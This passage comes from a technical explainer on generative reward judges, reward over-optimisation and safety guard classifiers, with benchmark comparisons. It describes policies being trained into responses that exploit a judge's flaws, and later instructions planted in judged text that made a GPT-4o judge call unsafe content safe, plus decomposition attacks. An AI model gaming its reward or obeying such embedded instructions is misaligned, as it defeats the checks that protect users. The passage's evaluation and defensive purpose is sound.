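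With only 100 test questions, the gap between 0.643 and 0.594 could be due to chance. The 95% intervals are 0.573 to 0.708 for the model trained with the probe and 0.523 to 0.662 for the one trained with the generative judge. A cautious reading is that the small probe worked about as well as the generative judge in a tenth of the judging time.

The largest probe seems to have failed because it scored nearly every response close to the maximum. In the eight groups of four responses that the researchers examined from late in training, this 8-billion-parameter probe scored every response above 0.95, and the average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005. It was 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and 0.102 for the generative judge. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when it is this small, meaningless differences in score can become large advantages.

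The average rewards also suggest over-optimisation. The 8-billion-parameter probe gave its model's responses an average reward of 1.00, but GPT-4o scored that model at 0.506. The smaller probe's average reward was 0.91, against a GPT-4o score of 0.643, and the generative judge's was 0.71, against 0.594. The generative judge's rewards were therefore the closest to GPT-4o's scores, though the gaps are only approximate because the rewards and scores come from different questions.

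GPT-4o both labelled the probes' training data and gave the final scores, which may favour the probes. Two other checks support the improvement over the untrained model. In a blind comparison, a member of the research team preferred the model trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained model on 6. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Neither check included the model trained with the generative judge.

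### A live test with shoppers

Generative rewards can still be useful despite over-optimisation. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *E-GenRM*, used one to improve a shopping assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, and tested the result with customers.

The judge reads a conversation and two possible responses. It writes a weighted list of criteria, such as budget or material, and scores both responses on each one, citing evidence from the conversation and the product information. A fixed calculation combines the scores.

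The training labels came largely from shoppers' later behavior. For example, if a shopper compared three products and later bought one, the response consistent with that purchase counted as the better one. The judge learned first by imitation and then through GRPO. It received a reward for choosing correctly, and a second model added as much as 0.25 for factual claims that the visible evidence supported.

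The researchers then trained the shopping assistant with their 27-billion-parameter judge and, separately, with a prompted Gemini model they had calibrated with expert help. A third model scored the assistant's responses for product suitability, general quality and fit with the shopper's preferences.

| Training method | Average score with Gemini as judge | Average score with the trained judge |
|---|---|---|
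| None | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| DPO | 0.686 | 0.705 |
| GRPO | 0.715 | 0.728 |

The trained judge was also slightly more accurate than Gemini on the paper's own benchmark, so in this case the more accurate judge trained the better model.

In a 14-day live test against a control, the share of conversations in which the assistant gave effective help rose by 1.39 percentage points, and user satisfaction rose by 2.33 points. If the training had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time for the first measure and 1% for the second. The time within which the assistant delivered 99% of its responses fell by 18%.

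These results are more convincing than another model's ratings, because a response that only appeals to a judge is unlikely to make customers more satisfied. But Sun and colleagues describe the other assistant in the live test only as the control, so the test supports the training as a whole. It doesn't show that training with their judge worked better for customers than training with Gemini or a scalar reward model would have.

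### Combining a judge with software tests

Software tests provide a verifiable reward, but they only check the end result, so an agent that makes avoidable errors and then fixes them gets the same reward as one that works efficiently.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, added a generative judge for the intermediate steps. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, and the judge chose one using a rubric that covered the suggested workflow, useful information, planning and errors. They kept only attempts whose final code passed its tests, then fine-tuned the agent on 500 of these.

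The agent originally solved 28.0% of 500 test problems. Training on attempts selected by tests alone raised this to 36.6%. When the judge chose among three actions at each step, the agent solved 39.3%, and when it chose among five, the agent solved 42.6%. The agent also needed fewer steps, averaging 32.0 instead of 35.2.

The judge seemed to help even when it was weaker than the agent. It could solve 43% of the problems, while the agent started at 48.0%. The agent rose to 50.6% with the judge's help and fell to 46.8% with tests alone. That gap is small for 500 problems. The judge could also read the correct solution while choosing, so its task was much easier than the agent's.

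This arrangement limits over-optimisation in two ways. An attempt that fails the tests never enters the training data, even if the judge scores it highly, and the judge selects the data once instead of rewarding the agent through repeated updates. Huang and colleagues leave using the judge as a reward in reinforcement learning to future work.

### Reducing the effect of judge errors

Generative judges have sometimes approved answers that lack substance, and a model in training can learn to produce more of whatever the judge approves. Developers can correct the judge's mistakes, combine several judgements, or update the judge as the trained model changes.

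Sun and colleagues noticed that their judge's remaining mistakes mostly came when it compared two responses that both met the shopper's stated requirements. They selected 135 difficult examples, including pairs with nearly equal scores and pairs on which about half of a teacher model's judgements were wrong, and retrained the judge on a mix of these and ordinary examples. For a 9-billion-parameter judge, this raised accuracy by 5.1 points more than the same kind of training without the difficult examples. But the judge's criteria then covered less of the reference list, so fixing one kind of mistake may have made the judge worse in another way.

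More training doesn't help when the judge lacks the facts it needs. Sun and colleagues let their larger judge search product information and reviews, which raised its accuracy from 82.6% to 86.3%. After they trained it to search only when necessary, its accuracy was 87.4%, and it searched in 22% of judgements instead of 96%. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its screens, describes a similar approach called ProRe, in which the judge has another model check the live environment instead of relying on a record of what the agent did.

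An ensemble combines several judgements. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. Sampling one judge repeatedly is the easiest way to build an ensemble, but the samples share that judge's biases. Raychev and colleagues found only modest gains in accuracy from voting over 5 or 16 critiques, and used a single critique per ordering in training to save computation. Different models should share fewer mistakes, although the model being trained could still learn to exploit the ones they do share.

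Developers can also keep the trained model close to its starting point, which limits how far its responses move from those the judge was trained on. In DPO, they do this by using a larger β. A larger β didn't help in the story-writing experiment, where the reference judge's peak rating was under 400 with β = 0.1 and over 1,100 with β = 0.002. A tight limit can prevent useful changes as well as harmful ones.

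The most direct way to handle the change in the model's responses is to keep updating the judge. The developer periodically collects responses from the current model, gets them labeled and trains the judge further on them. WebRL, a system for training web-browsing agents, updates its reward model this way on the agent's current attempts. Wang and colleagues similarly updated the scalar model that scored their judge's critiques.

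Each refresh needs reliable new labels. These labels are cheap for a probe trained on a few thousand GPT-4o verdicts, but expensive if experts have to read long responses. Labels from a language model also carry over that model's blind spots. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, keeping a judge reliable under sustained training is still an open problem.

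## How does a moderation classifier decide?

A moderation classifier helps a live product decide what to do with a single exchange, usually while a user is waiting. It estimates the probability that a request or response breaks a safety policy, and the application compares this estimate with a threshold. Classifiers compute the estimate in very different ways, but the task is difficult for all of them because harmful exchanges are rare.

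### From text to action

*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a guard model of the same name, includes an example in which the owner of a timid dog asks for help making it more aggressive. The response recommends obedience training, then using rewards to train aggressive behaviour, and suggests working with a professional trainer.

The classifier receives the request and the response, and in many designs a list of harm categories such as violence, privacy violations and animal abuse. If it gives the response a 0.7 probability of being unsafe, an application with a threshold of 0.5 treats the response as unsafe, while one with a threshold of 0.8 sends it to the user. In the system that Li and colleagues describe, the main model replaces an unsafe response with a new one, which goes through the same check, and an unsafe request gets an automatic refusal.

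The dataset labels this response unsafe, in the animal abuse category, but another annotator might have read it as ordinary advice about guard dogs. A classifier trained on labels like these also learns how its annotators treated borderline cases.

### Checking the request and checking the response

An application can check the request before the main model writes anything, which avoids generating a response it would have to discard. But the request alone doesn't determine what the main model will write. In an example from NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, the documentation for a guard model, a user asks how to shoplift without getting caught and the main model declines to help. The guard should label the request "harmful" and the response "unharmful". A harmless request can also get a harmful response, for example when it leads the main model to a web page that someone has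 filled with malicious text.

A classifier that checks responses also needs the request as input, because the meaning of a short response often depends on it. "Yes, double the amount" is harmless after a question about sugar in a cake but could be dangerous after one about a child's medicine.

A guard model that reads both the request and the response may label a safe response unsafe because the request is unsafe. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. The correct label for the response was "safe" both times. With the unsafe request, the share of responses labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 points for WildGuard, another open guard model. The share barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging requests and responses.

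### An encoder with a classification layer

An encoder is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, h, without generating anything. A classification layer then computes a probability for each harm category k, using learned weights w_k and a learned constant b_k:

p_k = σ(w_k · h + b_k)

This is the same formula as for the probes that Xie and colleagues used as rewards, but training a moderation classifier usually adjusts the encoder too. If the dog response has a raw score of 0.8 for animal abuse and −3.0 for violence, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.05. Each category has its own probability, so a response can belong to several categories, and a developer can set stricter thresholds for some categories than for others.

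OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that traditional classifiers infer the rules of a safety policy from thousands of examples that developers have labeled according to that policy. The classifier doesn't use the policy itself when it calculates a decision. Such classifiers can be accurate, fast and cheap to run, but developers have to retrain them if the policy changes.

### A guard that generates its label

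A one-token guard is a language model that is given the exchange and prompted to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Its score is the probability of "unsafe", calculated from the logits of the two words as in a one-word reward model. Logits of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 1.2 for "safe" give 0.69, the same as a raw score of 0.8 in a classification layer. The score is available after the model has processed the text once, though the guard may then generate a category. These guards give no reasons. In Li and colleagues' tests, the output of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, averaged 1.3 words.

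Lek and colleagues argue that training a model to predict only this one token encourages shortcuts, because the model can rely on any feature that separates the safe and unsafe training examples. To look for shortcuts, they revealed requests to several guards a tenth at a time. The probability of "unsafe" often jumped from low to near-certain when a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the request made it harmless. In one example, moving the phrase within the request could reverse the verdict.

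Some guards can explain a decision after making it. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, an Alibaba model that takes its initial decision from the first token and explains it only on demand. This keeps the decision fast, but the explanation comes too late to correct it.

### A guard that reasons first

A reasoning guard writes its reasoning before the label. The probability of "unsafe" therefore depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt, which usually contains the safety policy and the exchange. A reward model that writes a critique calculates its judgment in the same way, but its prompt contains a question about correctness instead of written rules.

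Reasoning can help the guard work out which rule applies to an unclear case, but it takes longer. GuardReasoner, an earlier reasoning guard, averaged 211 words per output in Li and colleagues' tests. The score may also be less useful, because the label usually follows from the reasoning. *RRC* found that a judge's verdict probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1 after a critique. If a reasoning guard's scores were similar, moving the threshold would change few decisions.

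### Which label explains the text better?

The usual question for a guard is which label is more probable given the text. Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard reverses this and computes how probable the text is under each label. For a response, the score is:

s = log p(response | request, "unsafe") − log p(response | request, "safe")

A positive score means that, given the request, the response is more probable under the unsafe label than under the safe one. LLaDA-Guard checks requests in the same way, by comparing the probability of the request under the two labels.

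LLaDA-Guard is built on LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of them. LLaDA-Guard hides about 15% of the response's tokens at random and measures how well the model predicts them given the label "unsafe" and given the label "safe". It then scales the result up to the length of the whole response.

Suppose a response has 40 tokens and the guard hides six. Their log-probabilities add up to −12.0 with the "unsafe" label and −12.3 with the "safe" label. Multiplying both by 40/6 gives −80 and −82, so s = 2.0. LLaDA-Guard averages over three random selections of tokens for each label, then converts the score into a probability:

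p(unsafe) = p(text | unsafe) / (p(text | unsafe) + p(text | safe)) = σ(s)

For a score of 2.0, the probability is 0.88. The conversion uses Bayes' rule and assumes that unsafe and safe texts are equally common.

Lek and colleagues trained the guard on 40,000 labelled examples with a two-part loss. The first part pushes the correct label's score above the other label's. With that part alone, the model could give the real text a tiny probability under both labels, as long as the correct label scored higher. The second part therefore trains the model to predict the hidden words well under the correct label.

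Because every word of the response can affect the score, LLaDA-Guard can also identify the words that made a text look unsafe, by hiding one word at a time and recalculating the score. Scoring a response with two labels and three selections takes six passes through the model, which can run in parallel, while a one-token guard needs only one. When the same trained model predicted the label directly, its F1 score fell by about 4 points on average, but it had been trained only for the reconstruction task.

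### Three meanings of "generative"

Researchers call one-token guards, reasoning guards and LLaDA-Guard generative, but they mean different things by it.

| Design | What it computes | Why people call it generative |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a classification layer | Probability of each category | They don't |
| One-token guard | Probability that the next token is "unsafe" | It generates its label |
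| Reasoning guard | A label that follows written reasoning | It generates its reasons and its label |
| LLaDA-Guard | Probability of the text under each label | It models the text itself |

In statistics, a generative classifier models the text given the label, and a discriminative classifier models the label given the text. By that definition, one-token guards and reasoning guards are discriminative even though they write their answers, and LLaDA-Guard, which reaches its decision without writing anything, is generative.

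### How a reasoning guard learns

GSPR is a good example of how developers train reasoning guards. Its training data include 19 lists of harm categories with 167 rules in total, some of them from technology companies' human-resources policies and education. Each training prompt contains a sample of the rules from one list, including the rule that the text breaks, if any. Because the rules change from prompt to prompt, the guard has to read them.

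The first stage is imitation. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash examples with the correct labels and had it explain how each rule applied. They discarded outputs with the wrong format or labels and kept 1,383 for fine-tuning.

The second stage is GRPO. The guard writes five outputs for each example, and a program calculates the reward:

reward = format × (0.55 × safety + 0.45 × category)

The safety and category terms are each 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The format term is 0 if the output breaks the required format, mixes languages or repeats itself too much. It is 0.5 if the guard writes too much after its reasoning, and 1 otherwise. GSPR's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The five outputs for the dog response might look like this:

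| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, animal abuse | 1.00 | +0.59 |
| Unsafe, violence | 0.55 | +0.14 |
| Unsafe, animal abuse, with too much text after the reasoning | 0.50 | +0.09 |
| Safe | 0 | −0.41 |
| Unsafe, animal abuse, in a mixture of English and Chinese | 0 | −0.41 |

A long-winded correct answer receives slightly less reward here than a concise one with the wrong category. GSPR's outputs became much shorter. For the version built on Qwen2.5, the average length fell from 291 words after imitation to 34 after reinforcement learning.

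The category reward mostly helped the guard identify the right rule. In a separate test, removing it lowered category accuracy from about 79% to 72%, while accuracy in separating safe from unsafe content stayed at 87%.

The reward doesn't check the reasoning, a weakness shared by verdict-only training of reward models. For the dog response, GSPR gives the correct label and category, but its explanation covers only the owner's request, not the response it is supposed to judge. Li and colleagues asked two students to review explanations for 80 correct verdicts, and both accepted 74. However, all 80 verdicts were about requests, so the review couldn't reveal this kind of mistake. Among 80 wrong verdicts, the guard misinterpreted a rule in 20, flagged allowed content in 17 and contradicted its own reasoning in 10.

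Imitation alone can also produce a reasoning guard. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave larger models more than 210,000 correctly labelled examples of text, images, video and audio, and had them write critiques. The guard then learned to reproduce the labels, categories and critiques. As in GSPR's first stage, the larger models were given the correct label before they wrote, so they could justify it convincingly without showing how a guard might have reached it.

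### Changing the policy without retraining

Putting new rules in the prompt works only if the guard model has learned to use them. When Li and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 their lists of categories, it correctly judged content safe or unsafe 79% of the time but named the correct category only 2% of the time. It kept using the fixed output format from its training.

OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model in two sizes, to classify text under any written policy included in the prompt. It returns a decision and its reasoning. OpenAI's examples are a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. If the forum changes its rules, it only has to edit the prompt. OpenAI released a set of policies for teenage users as ready-made prompts in March 2026 (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*).

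gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI developed for its own use. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements under a given policy. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a simple way to connect the model to an application. The policy becomes the system message, an added instruction tells the model to end its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", and the software converts that word into a decision.

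Applying several policies at once is still difficult. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 46.3% accuracy for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one. A text counted as correct only if the model's labels were right for every policy in the prompt, so these figures understate accuracy on individual policies. For example, a model that is right about each of six policies 88% of the time would get all six right only 46% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

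OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that isn't in the policy. A developer who reads the reasoning to learn why the model flagged a post should therefore check it against the policy.

NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, a model with 4 billion parameters, takes a request, a response and a policy in one prompt and can work with or without written reasoning. In one example, the policy forbids investment advice, the user asks about buying Bitcoin, and the response breaks the policy by recommending that the user put half of their portfolio into it. The same response could be acceptable under a policy that allowed such advice.

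NVIDIA recommends turning reasoning off for standard harm categories and on for complex or new policies. To keep the reasoning short, it trained the guard on one-sentence explanations taken from a larger model's output. A newer NVIDIA guard, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, supports reasoning and custom policies for exchanges that include an image.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a product handles one million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 90%, meaning it catches 90% of the harmful exchanges. Its false-positive rate is 1%, meaning it flags 1% of the harmless ones.

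| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The classifier flags 10,890 exchanges, of which 900 are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is 8%. For half of the flagged exchanges to be harmful at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

The same classifier would score much higher on a balanced test. Given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges, it would flag 900 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. Its F1 score would be 0.94, compared with 0.15 on the live traffic. Many public tests are closer to this balance. One response set that Li and colleagues used has 1,500 safe responses and 1,386 unsafe ones. Recall and the false-positive rate are better guides to live performance than precision and F1 because they don't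 depend on how common harm is. They can still change if live exchanges differ from the test examples.

The probability that a text is unsafe also depends on how common unsafe texts are. LLaDA-Guard converts a score of 2.0 into a probability of 88%, using a formula that assumes half of all texts are unsafe. If only one in 1,000 is unsafe, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.7% for the same score.

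### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones. The invented figures below illustrate how large this effect can be for one million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 970 | 39,960 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 700 | 999 | 41% |

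Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 70 more harmful exchanges but also raises about 30,000 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. If a missed harm is c times worse, the best threshold is 1 / (1 + c). A developer who considers a missed harm nine times worse should therefore flag every exchange with a probability of harm above 0.1.

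This rule requires probabilities that are calibrated for live traffic, so that about 80% of exchanges with a score of 0.8 are harmful, for example. On seven test sets, Lek and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 9 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard and 14 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Overconfidence also makes the threshold harder to use. If nearly every score is below 0.01 or above 0.99, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changes almost no decisions.

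Guard models that output only a label have no threshold to adjust. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is a rough substitute, since developers can treat content with that label as safe or unsafe depending on the product.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. A precision of 2% would be unacceptable if every alarm blocked a user, but it can be reasonable if an alarm only triggers a slower, more careful check. With the threshold at 0.2, that check would have to examine about 4% of all exchanges.

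## Which is better at detecting unsafe responses?

On standard harm categories, small classifiers detect unsafe content about as well as guard models that write out their reasoning, with far less computation. Generative judges are more useful when the safety policy is new, because they can read it from the prompt. The evidence for both claims comes from prompted judges and guard models. None of the studies compared here tests a generative reward model trained on human preferences against a classifier on the same safety labels.

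### Relative and absolute judgements

A judge trained on preferences has to rank one of two responses higher even if both are unsafe, while a moderation classifier can flag both or neither.

Suppose a judge gives these scores to the responses to two requests:

| Request | Response | Correct label | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dangerous instructions with a warning | Unsafe | 3.0 |
| A | The same instructions without a warning | Unsafe | 1.0 |
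| B | A polite refusal | Safe | 0.5 |
| B | A threat against the user | Unsafe | −1.0 |

The judge ranks the better response higher for both requests, so its pair accuracy is 100%. A developer could use the judge as a filter by blocking every response that scores below a threshold. Any threshold low enough to allow the polite refusal also allows both sets of instructions, so the filter catches at most one of the three unsafe responses. This can happen because preference training compares only responses to the same request, so scores for different requests aren't on the same scale.

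For classifiers, researchers usually report an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the filter blocks only the threat, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, so its F1 score is 0.50 even though its pair accuracy is perfect. The two measures also have different baselines. Guessing gives a pair accuracy of 50%, while flagging every response gives an F1 score of 0.67 if half of the responses are unsafe and 0.13 if 7% are.

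In a fair test, the judge would score each response alone, and researchers would set a threshold on separate data and measure how many unsafe responses the judge catches at a fixed false-positive rate. AUROC is also suitable. It is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen unsafe response as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one. This resembles pair accuracy, but the two responses can come from different requests. In the example, AUROC is only 0.33.

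### Encoders against prompted judges

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), by Jeon, Medler and colleagues at the consultancy PwC, compared encoders with prompted judges and guard models on the same responses. The researchers collected 563,216 responses from 16 language models and had seven judges label each one harmful or safe. They then trained two small encoders from the Ettin family on the majority labels.

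The test used 42,899 responses that four newer models gave to prompts from other benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate. Some prompts were given to the models directly, and others were part of multi-step attacks.

| System | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge | Prompted judge | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.767 |
| SorryBench judge | Prompted judge | 0.585 | 0.888 | 0.706 |
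| JailbreakBench judge | Prompted judge | 0.781 | 0.507 | 0.615 |
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | Encoder | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.547 |
| Ettin, 400 million | Encoder | 0.304 | 0.854 | 0.449 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | Guard model | 0.440 | 0.342 | 0.385 |
| Claude judge | Prompted judge | 0.190 | 0.994 | 0.319 |
| StrongReject | Prompted judge | 0.172 | 0.900 | 0.289 |

Prompted judges have the three highest scores in this table and the two lowest. The Claude judge and StrongReject use the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions and scoring rules. Their agreement on the training data was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.033, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The instructions given to a judge can evidently matter more than whether it is generative.

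The labels in this test are a serious weakness because they describe only the prompts, not the responses. If a model safely refuses a harmful prompt, a judge that correctly calls the refusal safe can be marked wrong. The reported precision and recall also imply that only about 5% of the examples had a harmful label, which is surprisingly low for prompts from two safety benchmarks. Two of the judges may also have an advantage because they follow the evaluation methods of the benchmarks that supplied the prompts.

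Jeon and colleagues also tested the encoders on examples where the judges largely agreed. The F1 scores rose to 0.800 for the smaller encoder and 0.894 for the larger one, and they concluded that noisy labels were a major limit on performance. But removing disputed examples also removes many of the hardest ones, so the increase can't be due to cleaner labels alone. The prompted judges' scores on this subset are not comparable, because the selection guaranteed the judges a precision of 1.

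### The same guard with and without reasoning

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran a more controlled test of written reasoning. Na trained two versions of a 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 127,465 examples from GuardReasoner, using the same training schedule. Each example included safety labels and a written chain of reasoning. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the labels, and the other learned to write only the labels.

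| Model | F1 with reasoning | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion parameters | 81.35% | 81.42% |
| T5, 220 million | 72.97% | 80.02% |
| LeanGuard, 395 million | – | 82.90% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs and three tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting harmful responses and recognising refusals. The difference between the two Llama versions is too small to matter. Na gives less weight to the T5 result because a small model can lose coherence while generating a long output.

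LeanGuard is an encoder with a classification layer for each task. Its score was close to those of the original GuardReasoner models, which reached 82.05% with 1 billion parameters and 82.50% with 3 billion. A small classifier can therefore be sufficient, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models have different architectures. Na also extends the finding about reasoning to 3-billion-parameter models, although the paper reports no label-only model of that size.

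The results varied between tests. LeanGuard matched or beat the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner on 9 of 13 test sets, but on responses from HarmBench, a collection of harmful tasks, LeanGuard scored 81.6% and GuardReasoner scored 84.5%.

A broader survey, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, is consistent with the main result. It tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard had the highest recall, 84.0%, beating the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before giving a verdict. But recall doesn't measure how much harmless content each guard flagged.

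Na also tested LeanGuard with incorrect training labels. When 30% of the labels were randomly corrupted, its F1 score in one training run fell only from 83.04% to 80.56%. A T5 model that wrote only labels fell from 80.02% to 75.43%. This shows that LeanGuard tolerates random errors, but Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels, so we can't tell which tolerates them better. Real labelling errors are also less random. If annotators consistently mistake medical advice for drug abuse, a classifier can learn to make the same mistake.

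### New safety policies

When a safety policy changes, a developer can edit a generative judge's prompt but has to retrain a classifier with a fixed output layer. Retraining may not require a full dataset, since LeanGuard reached an F1 score of 81.43% with a quarter of its training examples. That quarter was still about 32,000 examples, though, and a developer may have none for a new rule.

Generative judges also need training to apply written rules well. On OpenAI's test with several safety policies at once, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the original gpt-oss-120b and 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a general-purpose reasoning model. All three models reason, so gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's gain over gpt-oss-120b came from training on the task.

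A more direct test is to turn reasoning on and off in a guard that accepts custom rules. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports scores for a 4-billion-parameter guard in both modes on two benchmarks, DynaGuardrail and CoSA. The model card doesn't name the metric, but higher appears to be better.

| Safety policy | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuardrail: general safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
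| DynaGuardrail: finance | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| DynaGuardrail: tax | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DynaGuardrail: prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CoSA: game development | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| CoSA: public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CoSA: book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| CoSA: Arabic language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CoSA: film production | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Reasoning raised five scores, lowered three and left one unchanged. The largest gain was 11 points, for game development, and the largest loss was 13 points, for film production. Average scores with and without reasoning differed by less than a point on each benchmark. A guard can therefore apply custom rules without writing its reasoning, but a developer would have to test both modes on the rules that matter to the product.

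### Safety policies from many fields

In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on rules from eight fields. They collected more than 150 official documents, such as platform guidelines and professional codes, and had GPT-4o extract over 1,000 safety rules from them. They used language models with weak safety training to write examples that broke each rule. They then had matching safe examples written on the same topics, so a guard couldn't rely on the topic alone.

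GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, had the highest F1 scores of the systems tested on all three types of social media content, but Granite Guardian, a 3-billion-parameter guard model from IBM, beat it everywhere else. The table shows some of the F1 scores.

| Field | Prompted GPT-4o | Granite Guardian, 3 billion | Llama Guard 4 | Azure Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging on social media | 76.8% | 71.1% | 62.1% | 20.2% |
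| EU AI Act | 50.8% | 67.9% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Finance | 85.9% | 90.4% | 58.5% | 0.0% |
| Law | 71.0% | 80.2% | 56.6% | 0.6% |
| Education | 62.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 3.3% |
| Code generation | 49.0% | 63.8% | 39.0% | 0.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 83.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 3.3% |

Azure Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, missed almost all unsafe content outside social media. Its scores were probably low because it screens for harms such as violence and hate, which don't include insider trading. Granite Guardian's results show that a small guard model can cover many of these fields without a large general-purpose judge.

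GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better. The benchmark mixes statements, requests and conversations, so it doesn't test only responses. It also includes no reasoning guard.

New versions of a guard can cover more kinds of harm. On rules from Instagram, Llama Guard's F1 score for misinformation rose from 0.045 in the first version to 0.692 in the fourth. But its score for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth, so training a guard on new risks may make it worse at detecting ones it already covered.

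A judge that follows written instructions may also follow instructions that an attacker puts in the text being judged. Kang and colleagues used only unsafe examples that five leading guards had all flagged, and added a claim that the harm categories had changed, an unrelated reasoning task, or an instruction on what to answer. The GPT-4o judge then labeled 64.5% of the examples safe, compared with 19.8% for WildGuard and 92.8% for the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian. All five guards were language models, so these results don't show whether an encoder would resist the attacks better.

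### Medicine, finance and law

Harm in a specialist field can be hard to recognise without knowledge of that field. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about voir dire, the questioning of potential jurors before a trial. The user asks how to use it to exclude jurors with diverse viewpoints, and the response gives what looks like ordinary advice on preparing questions. The researchers label the response harmful because of its purpose. A lawyer might dispute that label, but someone who didn't know the term could miss the issue.

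Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, then had GPT-4o write harmful requests about them and other models write the responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter guard model on this material and general safety data. The guard gives labels without reasoning.

| Guard | Finance responses | Medical responses | Legal responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 96.7% | 86.2% | 92.4% |
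| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 91.8% | 78.0% | 88.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.6% | 81.9% | 80.4% |
| WildGuard | 82.4% | 62.8% | 83.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

ExpGuard had the highest F1 score in every field, but its specialist training data explain little of its lead on responses. When Choi and colleagues removed those data, its overall F1 score fell only from 92.7% to 92.0% on responses, compared with a fall from 93.3% to 85.3% on requests. One possible reason is that the test responses came from the same models that wrote responses for the training set, so ExpGuard could learn to recognise how those models usually comply or refuse.

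The results show that a guard can do well in specialist fields without writing out its reasoning. The comparison includes no prompted judge or reasoning guard, so it doesn't establish whether such a guard does better than a generative judge. Models labelled the data, and experts checked only the finance labels, though they agreed closely with the models on those.

Generative judges still helped build ExpGuard. Three large language models wrote their reasoning before labelling each example, and Choi and colleagues kept only the examples that at least two models put in the same category. This slow process took place once, before training, so ExpGuard doesn't have to repeat it for every response.

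### Long conversations

Harm can depend on what happened earlier in a conversation. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and then asks the model to combine its answers. Jeon and colleagues argue that their encoders are weak against such attacks because the encoders read only the final question and response.

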